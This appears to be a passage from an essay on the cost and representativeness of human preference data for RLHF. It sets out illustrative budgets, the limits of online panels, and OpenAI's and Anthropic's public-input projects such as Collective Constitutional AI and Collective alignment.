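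In poorer countries, an online panel misses whole sections of the population. The Reuters Institute's *Methodology* describes a survey about news that YouGov ran in early 2026. The results for India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa represent only younger English speakers, because the institute couldn't reach representative samples of other groups online. In Kenya and Nigeria, it didn't survey anyone over 50.

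This is a reason to be cautious about Meta's Indian survey sample, which YouGov also recruited and Zhang and colleagues call nationally representative. Half of the Indian participants chose Hindi, so the sample included people outside the English-speaking minority. But the Reuters Institute puts internet use in India at 70 per cent, and the other 30 per cent couldn't have taken part.

A developer could reach people who aren't on a commercial panel by sending interviewers with tablets. The Integrated Values Survey has national samples from 92 countries, which shows that such people can be reached. If each interview cost $50, an invented figure, interviewing 385 people in each of 20 countries would cost $385,000. The main obstacle would be the months needed to hire interviewers, translate the material and visit people.

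### Two budgets

Suppose a university team has $50,000 and a large developer has $5 million. The university pays about $18.70 for a session like PRISM's. The developer would pay $20 per session in Britain or the United States, but the table uses $50 because the developer recruits in 20 countries and has to build its own panel in some of them. The $50 and the staff amounts are invented.

| Expense | University team | Large developer |
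|---|---|---|
| Sessions with people | 1,540 people, $28,700 | 46,200 people, $2.31 million |
| Expert judgments at $38 | None | 20,000, $760,000 |
| AI judgments at 1.2 cents | 100,000, $1,200 | 10 million, $120,000 |
| Staff, software and translation | $20,100 | $1.81 million |
| Total | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Comparisons from the sessions | about 42,000 | about 1.3 million |
| Groups of 385 people | 4 | 120 |

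The university's four groups could be younger and older adults in Britain and in the United States. If the university also wanted to separate men from women, it would need eight groups, which it could afford only by shortening the sessions. Cutting each session from 27 comparisons to eight would lower its cost to about $8.30, so the same budget would cover nine groups. The total would then fall to about 28,000 comparisons, which would matter if the team also wanted to train a reward model.

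The team could study many more groups if it only wanted to measure a general tendency, such as how often people prefer the shorter answer. Each person's judgments on different prompts would then all help answer the same question. At a ρ of 0.1, eight judgments from one person give as much information as 4.7 independent ones, so 82 people can replace 385 and a group costs about $680 instead of $3,200. However, the team would rely on an assumed ρ and on 82 volunteers being typical of their group.

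The large developer gets about 10,600 human comparisons from each of its 120 groups, enough in total to train a reward model. The sessions cost $2.31 million. Lambert guesses in Interconnects that Meta may have spent $10 million to $20 million on preference data for Llama 3.1, so the sessions cost 23 per cent of the low estimate and 12 per cent of the high one. If recruiting people in the hardest countries raised the average cost of a session to $100, the sessions would still cost less than half of the $20 million.

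### Whether price decides who is sampled

Price often determines whose judgments a small team collects. With $30,000, the team can hold sessions with about 1,600 people on Prolific or buy 2.5 million AI judgments. Kirk and colleagues write that the complexity and cost of collecting human feedback encourage researchers to take preferences from sites such as Reddit or to simulate people with language models. Lambert sees a benefit in cheap AI feedback because it has opened RLHF experiments to people who couldn't afford human data. He recommends that beginners try AI feedback first and thinks larger projects will probably add human feedback later.

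The argument is weaker for companies that already spend millions of dollars on human judgments. Lambert says leading developers treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests they don't see it merely as an expense to cut. These companies could also afford a broader sample. Assuming each participant spent half an hour on the task, a sample the size of HUMAINE's, with 23,404 participants, would cost about $200,000 at Prolific's current fee.

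Speed may matter more to these companies than price. A vendor with a trained workforce can deliver judgments on the newest model's answers every week, while recruiting and training 46,200 new people in 20 countries could take so long that the model changes before the data arrives.

But a group's general preferences probably change more slowly than the model does. If older Brazilians prefer formal answers in March, they probably still will in June. A developer could measure these preferences once with a broad sample, then use the results to check several models or to write guidelines for its usual annotators. So although the need for fresh data explains why a company buys most of its comparisons from a vendor, it doesn't explain why the company would never ask anyone else.

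Companies may also have priorities other than representativeness. RLHF began partly as a way to match models to human preferences, but Lambert thinks its practical use has shifted from that aim towards making models more effective for users. A company that mainly wants its annotators to spot errors and follow its guidelines has little reason to recruit people who match a census, so a lower price for representative samples wouldn't make it buy more of them.

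### What developers have asked the public

OpenAI's and Anthropic's projects on public opinion give some evidence of what limits them. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* had 1,000 Americans rank and submit statements about making AI safe. OpenAI agreed beforehand to consider and respond to the results.

About 1,000 Americans also took part in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*. They proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the rules with broad support into principles for an AI judge. But the participants never saw the answers the judge compared, and they had no say in how it applied the rules in particular cases.

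Anthropic called a representative American sample a "manageable first step". It mentions only a computing budget, which was one reason it trained smaller models. It also invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because without this screening, participants in its pilots had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. This left out people who paid little attention to AI. Paying participants more wouldn't have brought them in, but a short introduction to chatbots might have.

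For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four answers to every prompt. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed parts of it as a result. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

OpenAI acknowledges that its sample was small relative to the world's population, but a more serious problem is how few participants it had in most countries. About a third lived in the United States, which leaves an average of 37 in each of the other 18 countries and a margin of error of 16 points. If everyone had worked for two hours at an illustrative $17 an hour, the whole sample would have cost $34,000, and a company of OpenAI's size could have paid for ten times as many people.

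Staff time seems to have been scarcer. In one version of the process, a researcher read the participants' preferences and proposed changes to the Model Spec, which OpenAI says won't work well as it listens to more people. Testing the proposals also required hundreds of thousands of rankings, more than the staff who knew the document's intended meaning could supply, so a model had to apply the document for them.

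OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 participants and says the company wants much broader public input. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this work. A thousand people are enough for one national poll with a margin of error of about three percentage points. But only about 50 of them would come from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, so the margin for that group would be 14 points.

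Anthropic has since surveyed far more than 1,000 people. Its 51,993 interviews with Americans would have cost about $364,000 at $7 each, the rough estimate for YouGov's survey for Meta. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question about 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, an average of about 500 per country. These users were easy to find because they already had accounts, but they can't represent people who don't use Claude.

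Neither project collected preference judgments. The American survey covered people's hopes and fears for AI, and the interviews covered how people used it and what they wanted from it. Still, a company that can recruit about 1,000 people in most American states for an opinion survey could also ask them to compare pairs of answers. Anthropic plans to extend the survey beyond the United States, where it may have as much trouble reaching older and offline people as the Reuters Institute did.
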